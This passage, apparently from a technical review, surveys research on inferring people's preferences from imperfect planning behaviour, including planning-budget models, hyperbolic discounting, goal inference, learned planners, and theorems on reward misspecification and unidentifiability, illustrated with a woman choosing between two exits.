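| Infers the budget | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

From the new room she can find both exits with either planning budget, so her choice of B is good evidence that she prefers it. The observer can then explain her earlier walks by a small budget, and the probability of a small budget rises from 0.60 to 0.88. The Boltzmann observer, which ignores how hard an exit is to find, treats the walk to B as a mistake.

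Summing over budgets would ordinarily require the observer to simulate the person's search once for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and give an answer. A search that looks 20 steps ahead first looks 1 step ahead, then 2, and so on. If the observer records the best action at each stage, a single search gives the answers for all 20 budgets. If each further step takes the same amount of work, the single search takes 20 units of work, while separate searches would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

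### Five simulated walkers

Jacob and colleagues first tried the model on simulated walkers in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. Each walker searches outwards from its current position as far as its budget allows, then tends to head for the most promising place it has found. It judges a place by a weighted average of the exits' rewards, giving more weight to nearby exits and ignoring walls when it estimates distance. The five walkers had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps.

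The budget model predicted 44 per cent of the walkers' next moves in situations that were not used to fit it. The Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent, and a model that gave everyone a budget of 20 predicted 16 per cent.

These were ideal conditions, because the model used to interpret the routes had also generated them. It already correctly described how the walkers searched, how they judged a place and what form their random errors took, so only its parameter values had to be estimated. Jacob and colleagues call the maze a pedagogical example and use it to show that the method is feasible. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline. It valued a move by the best exit the walker could still reach afterwards, and deducted nothing for distance. If walkers can turn round, they can reach the best exit after any move, so the model gives every move the same value. This may be why it did worse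 than guessing at random among the four directions, which would be right 25 per cent of the time.

The method recovered the walkers' budgets almost perfectly. The researchers conclude from this that the remaining prediction errors came from the inferred rewards, although some errors were unavoidable because the walkers chose partly at random. They do not report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, so the maze results are stronger evidence that an observer can infer budgets than preferences.

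The researchers also did not test the observer on walkers who searched in some other way. The six-state task suggests how it could misread them. People in that task searched past small losses but often stopped at large ones, which no single search depth explains. An observer that allows only for depth would have to infer either that the budget happened to be small whenever a large loss came up or, like the Boltzmann observer, that the person minds large losses more than she does.

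### Colour names and chess moves

The other two tests used human data. In the first, a speaker sees three colours and has to describe one of them so that a listener can pick it out. If people would normally call the target "purple" but another colour is more purple, the speaker may call the target "blue". The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a budget of zero uses the ordinary word, while a speaker with a budget of one considers how a literal-minded listener would understand the word.

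The recordings covered 46,994 rounds from 948 games. The model had to infer from the speaker's words which colour she meant. The researchers knew the answer, so this does test whether the model can recover a hidden intention. But including the budget hardly improved accuracy. A model that did not reason about the other player was 83.3 per cent accurate. The budget model, with a separate budget distribution for each skill level, was 84.0 per cent accurate, compared with 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann model fitted in the same way. When the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model.

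The inferred budgets were easier to interpret than the Boltzmann model's coefficient. The latent budget model classified the weakest pairs of players as purely literal speakers and stronger pairs as a mixture of literal and strategic speakers. The Boltzmann coefficient showed no such clear pattern.

The chess test assumes that every player wants to win, so there are no preferences to infer. The budget is the number of positions a player examines, and the observer only predicts her next move. The researchers trained a neural network on about six million moves from online games to supply a player's first impressions and her judgment of a position, then fitted the budgets to a smaller set. The budget model correctly predicted about 44.2 per cent of 12,040 test moves. The best earlier method, which fits how far a player trusts her first impression over her search, predicted between 43.6 and 43.8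 per cent, or roughly 40 to 65 fewer moves. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as they should if they measure thinking.

So the human data support the budget as a description of how much people think, but they don't show that accounting for the budget reveals what people want, because the colour game offered only three possible intentions and the chess test took the goal as given.

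### Temptation and false beliefs

In an earlier paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) assume that people search completely and attribute their errors to other causes. The people they model may have false beliefs about the world, and they discount the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means steeper discounting.

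In one of their examples, Alice sets out towards a vegetarian café but stops on the way at a doughnut shop. An identical shop was closer to her starting point, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 11 to her and a doughnut 6, and the café is six steps away and the nearer doughnut shop three. At the start, the café is worth 11/7 = 1.57 and the doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. Later she is one step from the second doughnut shop and three from the café. The doughnut is now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café 11/4 = 2.75, so she stops for a doughnut. With ordinary discounting, each step towards both places would raise their values in the same proportion, and she would never change her mind.

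Evans and colleagues call someone like Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer way round. From a person's routes, the observer infers how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, the type and strength of her discounting, and how much random error is in her choices. It computes the probability of every combination of these on a grid. Several explanations often remain plausible. Someone who takes the longer way to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed, may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

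The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of people thought so. The margin of error was 7 points, which includes an even split, so the experiment shows mainly that people don't simply count visits. In another, 71 people explained a single walk in their own words. The three best explanations were the same for the model and for people, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both cases.

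But the researchers had designed the walks, so there were no real walker's preferences to check the inferences against. People and the model could share a mistaken theory of behaviour. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for further work.

Their model assumes that a person considers every route to its end. If she stops looking after three steps, the model has to explain her walk to exit A some other way, such as by steep discounting or a belief that B is closed. Both explanations are consistent with her preferring B, which is better than the Boltzmann observer's conclusion. But the explanations call for different help. An observer who settled on steep discounting would see little point in telling her about exit B, although that may be all she needs.

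### Planning a little, acting and planning again

People also reveal their goals when they fail. In a computer game with doors, keys and gems, each key opens one door and then disappears. A player who wants the blue gem uses her only key on the first door in her way, and then can't open the next because she didn't collect more keys first. An observer who assumed she had full foresight would conclude that she never wanted the blue gem, because if she had, she would have collected enough keys before opening the first door.

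Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model such a player as follows:

1. She draws a random budget, which is the number of situations she will examine.
2. She searches towards her goal, preferring situations with a low total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. Chance plays some part in which one she examines next.
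3. When the budget runs out, she follows the partial plan to the last situation she selected.
4. When she gets there, or if something unexpected happens, she draws a new budget and plans again.

Opening the first door brings her closer to the gem, so a short search can easily select that move. Unlike a player with a strict horizon, she can head for a gem without having found a complete route to it, because she uses its estimated distance as a guide.

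The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives less weight to the hypotheses that predicted a different one. It extends a plan only when the player reaches its end, so it never has to solve the whole game for each goal in advance.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged at intervals which gem the player was after. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with this observer's and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann observer's. When a player turned back for a forgotten key, people switched to the right gem, but the Boltzmann observer still rated the wrong one as more likely because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely random error.

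The accuracy results are less one-sided. Three-quarters of the way through a route, the new observer ranked the right gem first 74 per cent of the time. A standard Boltzmann observer did so 33 per cent of the time, no better than chance, mainly because it had not finished calculating the long-run values. When the researchers showed it the routes beforehand to help with that calculation, it reached 80 per cent. But a quarter of the way through, it was still well behind, at 44 per cent against the new observer's 74. The new method's clearest advantages are therefore speed and early recognition.

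Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested what happens when the observer assumes the wrong planner. The table shows how often the observer ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point. In the second game, players stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

| Who produced the behaviour | Doors and keys | Block words |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed planner | 73% | 87% |
| A planner that gives up its search much sooner | 53% | 70% |
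| A planner that estimates distance differently | 90% | 43% |
| A Boltzmann-rational chooser | 58% | 82% |
| An optimal planner | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

The method of estimating distance mattered most. In the first game, the mismatched planner accounted for walls, and its routes became easier to interpret. In the second, it used a cruder estimate, and the observer's accuracy halved. The researchers attribute part of that drop to behaviour so erratic that any observer would struggle to interpret it.

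Of these designs, the one in the last row comes closest to recovering known goals from how people plan. It is a pilot with only five people and a choice among three or five goals. The observer also identifies a person's goal without estimating how much she values it relative to the others, which a helper would need to know if she had to choose between them.

### One mistake repeated, or many mistakes

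A program can also allow for systematic errors without describing anyone's search. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from a man who can walk to work by several routes and takes the same longer one four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats each day's choice as a separate draw. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

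P(policy) ∝ exp(β · expected total reward of the policy)

A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but keeps whichever one they have. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the man having a policy of taking the short route and 0.2 to him having a policy of taking the long one, and expects him to follow his policy on any given day with probability 0.95. Before the first day, the observer predicts the long route with probability 0.23. After seeing him take it once, the observer predicts it for the next day with probability 0.79.

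Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to turn a random list of numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for policies that were successful and varied. A second network learned from 50,000 simulated players to predict a player's next action from that player's earlier actions.

They tested the predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game about cooking soup together in a cramped kitchen. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games, although it had no human data before the episode began. However, players did nothing in most time steps, and a model that just predicts inaction scores well. Without those steps, the Boltzmann model improved, but the policy model still predicted better.

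A program trained to cooperate with the simulated policies also worked better with a stand-in for a human player than a program trained with Boltzmann partners did. Giving the first program a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, which is surprising if the benefit comes from learning a person's habits.

Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the reward function throughout and left reward inference to later work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known has no chance of finding the right reward when it is unknown. This is a sound objection to the Boltzmann model, but it doesn't show that the policy model would find the right reward.

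In the example of the two exits, suppose the woman's policy is either always A or always B, and the observer applies the Boltzmann formula once, to the value of a single walk. After one walk to A, the observer assigns the false hypothesis a probability of 0.89, as before. After ten walks the probability is still 0.89, because each walk reveals the same policy. The observer no longer becomes more certain with each repetition, but it still favors the false hypothesis.

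The design makes no assumption about how people search, so it can't be wrong about that. But it assumes that people usually have fairly good policies, and Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it may fail for someone who performs very badly. It also doesn't explain why a person made a mistake, so it can't show whether a map or a reminder would correct it.

### Budgets, memory and learning since 2025

The road-crossing and driving study by Kim and colleagues is the recent work most similar to the budget model, because it also combines one reward function with several planning depths. Its program first learns the reward while giving every depth equal weight, then estimates which depths a person uses in which situations. Training both at once predicted people's actions less well.

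The estimated depths are also uncertain. On the highway task, the measured change in a driver's depth near another car agreed only weakly between training runs, with a reliability of 0.17 to 0.28. Among drivers, this change was related to impulsivity after the researchers adjusted for their scores (p = 0.003), but the relation was weaker among pedestrians (p = 0.08). Kim and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by putting the same person under time pressure and seeing whether her estimated depth changes.

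*More Than Irrational* replaces the search budget with a memory limit. A simulated user looks at an object in one room and then has to choose the corridor marked with the same object, but at each step may forget what it saw. The observer knows the user's goal and how forgetting works, and has to estimate the user's forgetting rate and current beliefs. The observer's error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. Some forgetting rates were hard to tell apart at first because they led to similar actions.

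The study also shows why a helper would want to know the cause of a mistake. An assistant that used these estimates rarely interrupted users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users where to go. No human users took part, and the authors acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

The earlier designs are also limited to a short list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* describes the demonstrator's intention as a small computer program, which can include subgoals, a required order and physical constraints. It scores each program by running a robot planner. Programs can express many more goals, but the observer still has to know the planner.

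The designs from 2015 to 2023 also assume that a person plans the same way throughout the observation. Budgets may vary from move to move, but their distribution can't improve with practice as it did among the four-in-a-row players. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead studies someone who is still learning the task. In one version her average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero over time, and in another her behaviour approaches Boltzmann choice. The authors prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences, and prove that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

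## Learning the planner from data, and why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

The budget model can infer how far ahead a person looks, but its designers had to decide in advance how she searches. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid that decision by training a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then using the network to infer what she wanted.

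The network takes a map and a reward function and gives a probability for every action in every square. It runs an approximate version of Bellman's recursion, with details that it learns from data. Given the rewards behind some behaviour, a program can adjust the network until its output matches that behaviour. The program can then keep the network fixed and infer the rewards behind new behaviour by adjusting them until the network's output matches what the person did.

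### Two ways to learn a planner

Shah and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, the program is given the rewards behind 7,000 demonstrations, learns the planner from these, and then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others. In the second, it is given none of the rewards and relies on the assumption that the person plans fairly well. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. Both versions assume that the person plans in the same way on every map.

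The demonstrators were simulated planners on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One planner was optimal, one had a short horizon, two discounted hyperbolically, one was overconfident that its moves would work, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that chose moves by the Boltzmann formula. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

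| Program | All 12 demonstrators | Short horizon | Short horizon, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 77.0% | 90.8% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 81.0% | 95.6% |
| Learns planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 82.6% | 91.9% |

Learning the planner was better on average than either fixed assumption, but for the short-sighted demonstrator without noise, it was no better than assuming an optimal planner. The researchers suggest that a demonstrator who reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and that knowing this is enough for a good score. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the program got the other rewards right.

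All four programs in the table use the same kind of network, which is an imperfect planner. When the researchers replaced it with an almost exact calculation for an optimal planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from 86–89 per cent to 98 per cent. This calculation even scored 87.5 per cent for the short-sighted demonstrator, although it wrongly assumed full foresight. The network's planning errors therefore lowered the scores more than learning the bias raised them. The network had only ten rounds of calculation, which may have been too few to carry the value of a distant square across the map. However, the almost exact calculation scored only 9 per cent for a demonstrator who was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise.

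The initial assumption of near-optimality was essential. Without it, the program that learned planner and rewards together scored under 3 per cent. Yet this version better predicted what the demonstrators would do when the walls moved. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-optimality. Its planner and rewards together fitted the behaviour well, but the rewards were useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted.

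### Three explanations of one walk

Better networks would not remove this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if a program knew what a person would do in every possible situation, every reward function would still be compatible with her behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces exactly that behaviour whatever she wants.

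Other planners give less trivial explanations. The table shows three for the woman in the building, who walks to the nearer exit, A, and misses B.

| Planner | How she chooses | What she wants | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Best outcome within three steps | A is worth 1, B is worth 4 | Tell her about B |
| Reversed | Worst outcome within three steps | A is worth −1, B is worth −4 | Keep her away from both exits |
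| Greedy | Best reward for the very next step | 1 point for each step she actually takes, 0 for any other | Leave her alone |

With the discount factor of 0.95, the short-sighted planner values A at 0.90 and everything else in view at 0, and so goes to A. The reversed planner values A at −0.90 and everything else at 0, and goes to A because it is the worst option. The greedy planner gets a point for each step towards A and nothing for any other step.

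Watching her elsewhere doesn't help distinguish the planners. In a room two steps from both exits, the short-sighted planner compares 0.90 with 3.61 and leaves by B. The reversed planner compares −0.90 with −3.61 and also leaves by B. The greedy planner does the same because its reward function includes a point for each step towards B from that room. The budget observer could learn from this room only because its set of possible planners didn't include a reversed or greedy one.

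A helper that makes no assumptions about how a person plans has no safe option either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss. If it can only take the person to one of two exits, tossing a coin minimises its worst-case loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, is not enough to identify a person's planner and reward function from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function.

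The reversed explanation differs from the original only in two changes of sign, and "choose the worst" takes about as long to write as "choose the best". We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what the woman wants from its exact opposite.

A short program can turn any other explanation into the greedy one by running the planner, recording what it does, and awarding one point for doing that. If this program is 50 bits long, the greedy explanation is at most 50 bits longer than the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably a good deal longer, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, people offer more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can predict such offers without specifying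 which of them are mistakes.

But this last step is their conjecture, and it may be false for someone as simple as the woman in the building. The shortest description of everything she does could be "looks three steps ahead, A is worth 1, B is worth 4", in which case the greedy explanation needs the recipe in addition to that description. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so 50 extra bits would practically rule out the greedy explanation, but not the reversed one.

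The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the recipe and the changes of sign are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The theorem shows that behaviour and a general bias towards simplicity are not enough to identify people's preferences, but not that those preferences are unknowable. To infer them, a program also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as planning reasonably well. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

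One such assumption is that people plan near-optimally, which rules out the reversed planner, who always gets the worst result in view. But on its own, this assumption favours the greedy explanation, because a woman who wants to take exactly the steps she takes never makes a mistake. Shah and colleagues made it harder for their method to arrive at that explanation by attaching rewards to squares instead of moves and by starting from a network that already looked ahead.

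### What a Boltzmann model tolerates

A program can leave out the strange planners and assume Boltzmann choice. How wrong this model can be before the inferred rewards become misleading depends on what the program must get right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider tasks with finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function.

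A program that assumes the Boltzmann model can still find the best policy when the model is wrong, provided the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the truly best action most often in every state. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The woman in the building doesn't meet the second condition, because her usual choice at the entrance leads to A and the best one leads to B. If the program also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β.

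*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows for degrees of error by measuring the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. The inferred reward function is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if the person acts exactly like a Boltzmann chooser whose preferences are nearly the same as the person's own. The woman prefers B but acts like a Boltzmann chooser who strongly prefers A, so the guarantee doesn't cover her.

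They also prove that even a tiny change in behaviour can produce almost the maximum error. This is least surprising for someone who barely cares which exit she uses, because a slight change in how often she takes each one can reverse the preference a program infers. The distance does not depend on how strongly she cares, so the reversal counts in full even if it hardly matters to her.

### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

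The same study proves that if the program assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, the error can reach 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. The theorem covers optimal and Boltzmann planners with ordinary discounting, in any task where actions affect what happens next, provided that every reward function is possible.

For example, suppose a detour takes the woman into a room and out again on the next step. She would rather avoid it, because she loses 1 point by entering and nothing by leaving. Her discount factor is 0.95, but the program has it set to 0.96.

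The program infers from her choices that the detour is worth −1 to her. The true rewards explain this, but so would a gain of 959 points on entering and a loss of 1,000 on leaving, since the program assumes a discount factor of 0.96 and 959 − 0.96 × 1,000 = −1. Both explanations predict the same choices under the program's model, so more data can't separate them. But at her real discount factor of 0.95, the second explanation makes the detour worth 959 − 0.95 × 1,000 = +9. A program that used it would send her on a detour she wants to avoid.

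Gains and losses that cancel like this are an example of potential shaping, and the theorem depends on them. It matters much less if the program is limited to reward functions that place rewards only at the two exits. Suppose she were indifferent between exit A, two steps away, and exit B, six steps away. The program would infer that B is worth 1.23 times as much as A with the correct discount factor, and 1.18 times as much with the wrong one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

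They prove a similar result for transition probabilities. It applies when a person misjudges how likely her moves are to succeed, or plans on a map that is missing one of the walls, while the program assumes she knows the real maze.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, but their limit on the average error applies only if the person's choices respond to every reward and exactly one reward function fits the data best. The detour violates the second condition because two very different sets of rewards fit equally well.

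Their experiments avoided such ambiguity by leaving only one number unknown, which was the value of the goal in the grids and the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander. The human demonstrations of Lunar Lander came from ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they did not properly account for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and mixed it with near-optimal play to create models of varying accuracy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

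Hong and colleagues also derive a limit for a wrong discount factor:

average difference between the choices ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, it comes to 40. Predicting all four actions with equal probability, using no data at all, would never be off by more than ln 4, or about 1.4, on the same measure. The experiments are therefore better evidence than this formula that small mistakes about discounting can be harmless.

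Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues measure error by squared differences between rewards, which treats rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 as almost identical even though they lead to opposite actions. Both objections are fair, but the two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Skalse and Abate's theorems allow any reward function, whereas the program in Hong and colleagues' experiments was given most of it. Restricting the possible reward functions may also explain why roughly correct models often worked well for Chan and colleagues, whose random worlds allowed only 64 of them.

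### Ambiguity with the right planner

Even a program that knows exactly how a person discounts can fail to learn enough about that person's reward. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider people who discount hyperbolically and "bounded planners", who plan over a fixed horizon and count rewards within it in full. Skalse and Abate assume that the task ends within a fixed number of steps and that people choose by the Boltzmann formula, using the values as they see them.

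Even unlimited data provably can't identify what would be best for such a person under ordinary discounting, which is what a helper needs to know to make up for the person's short-sightedness. The proof covers almost every task of this kind, as long as the person weighs the next step's reward against an immediate one differently from an ordinary discounter.

For example, a bounded planner counts the next step in full, so a detour worth −1 to her could give her 99 on entering and lose her 100 on leaving. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss counts as 95, so the same detour is worth 99 − 95 = +4.

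This theorem doesn't cover the woman in the building, because she applies the ordinary discount factor of 0.95 within her three steps. A weaker theorem does cover her, and it shows that if a task can last longer than her horizon, the ambiguity arises in at least one possible layout. Both theorems again allow every reward function. The study leaves open what happens when the program is wrong about how the person discounts.

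### Setting the payoffs

Researchers can solve part of the problem by choosing the rewards themselves, as Shah and colleagues did in their first version and Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. If a woman earns 1 point at A and 4 at B, and chooses B when both are in view, she is not a reversed planner. This assumes that she wants the points and that she plans the same way when the program has to infer what she wants.

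Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that a person uses the same planner across tasks, because people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. In the planning experiments, people also looked less far ahead under time pressure and further ahead with practice, which is another reason to doubt the assumption.

A planner measured in one task can mislead a program that uses it in another. Suppose the woman looked three steps ahead in a calibration game with unfamiliar controls. In the building, she sees the whole way to both exits and walks to A because she prefers it. A program that still assumes a three-step horizon gives this preference a probability of 0.58, instead of the 0.89 it would give using her real horizon, because it allows that her choice may have been an oversight. If the calibration game is easier than the real task, the program will make the opposite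 mistake and treat an oversight as a preference.

### Changing the layout

A researcher can also move the exits so that different explanations predict different choices. The table compares three women. One values A at 4 and B at 1 and sees everything. The other two value A at 1 and B at 4, but one looks only three steps ahead and the other has a discount factor of 0.6.

| Steps to A and to B | Prefers A | Prefers B, three-step horizon | Prefers B, steep discounting |
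|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | A | A | A |
| 2 and 4 | A | A | B |
| 2 and 2 | A | B | B |

The women's choices across all three layouts distinguish them from one another. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining several environments makes the reward function less ambiguous, but Cao and colleagues assume that people choose optimally apart from a particular kind of randomness. If we don't know how people plan, each woman in the table has a reversed counterpart who makes the same choices in all three layouts.

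The method also assumes that she wants the same thing each time, learns nothing about B from one layout to the next, and keeps the same horizon. The last assumption may fail even among similar tasks, since people in the gem puzzles appeared to look further ahead when the puzzle required it. If the woman looks four steps ahead in the second layout, she will choose B, and the researcher will mistake her short horizon for steep discounting.

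### Clicks, response times and questions

Clicks can show what a person considered. If the woman has to click on an exit to see its value and never clicks on B, we can't infer from her walk to A how much she values B. Response times are less informative, because a long pause may mean that she searched further but doesn't show where.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where such evidence would help. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The call is the same either way, but if she looked only at the cards, she was probably after the money.

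That conclusion assumes that people look at what they use, and use it in the obvious way. A reversed planner who wanted to lose points could click in all the same places as someone who wanted to win them. Findings about planning from clicks may also not apply to silent thought, since people looked less far ahead in the eye-tracking task than in the click-to-reveal task.

In the building example, the easiest solution is to tell the woman about exit B and ask which exit she wants. This assumes that she answers sincerely and that how the question is asked doesn't affect her answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values change with the order of the questions, and that people fail to see some of their own biases. Asking whether she knew about B is therefore safer than asking whether her choice was rational.

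Asking her about this particular choice also avoids assuming that she plans the same way elsewhere. But the program has to identify what she might have missed before it can ask. And if the options lead to a long chain of consequences, she may have to look further ahead to answer than she did to choose.
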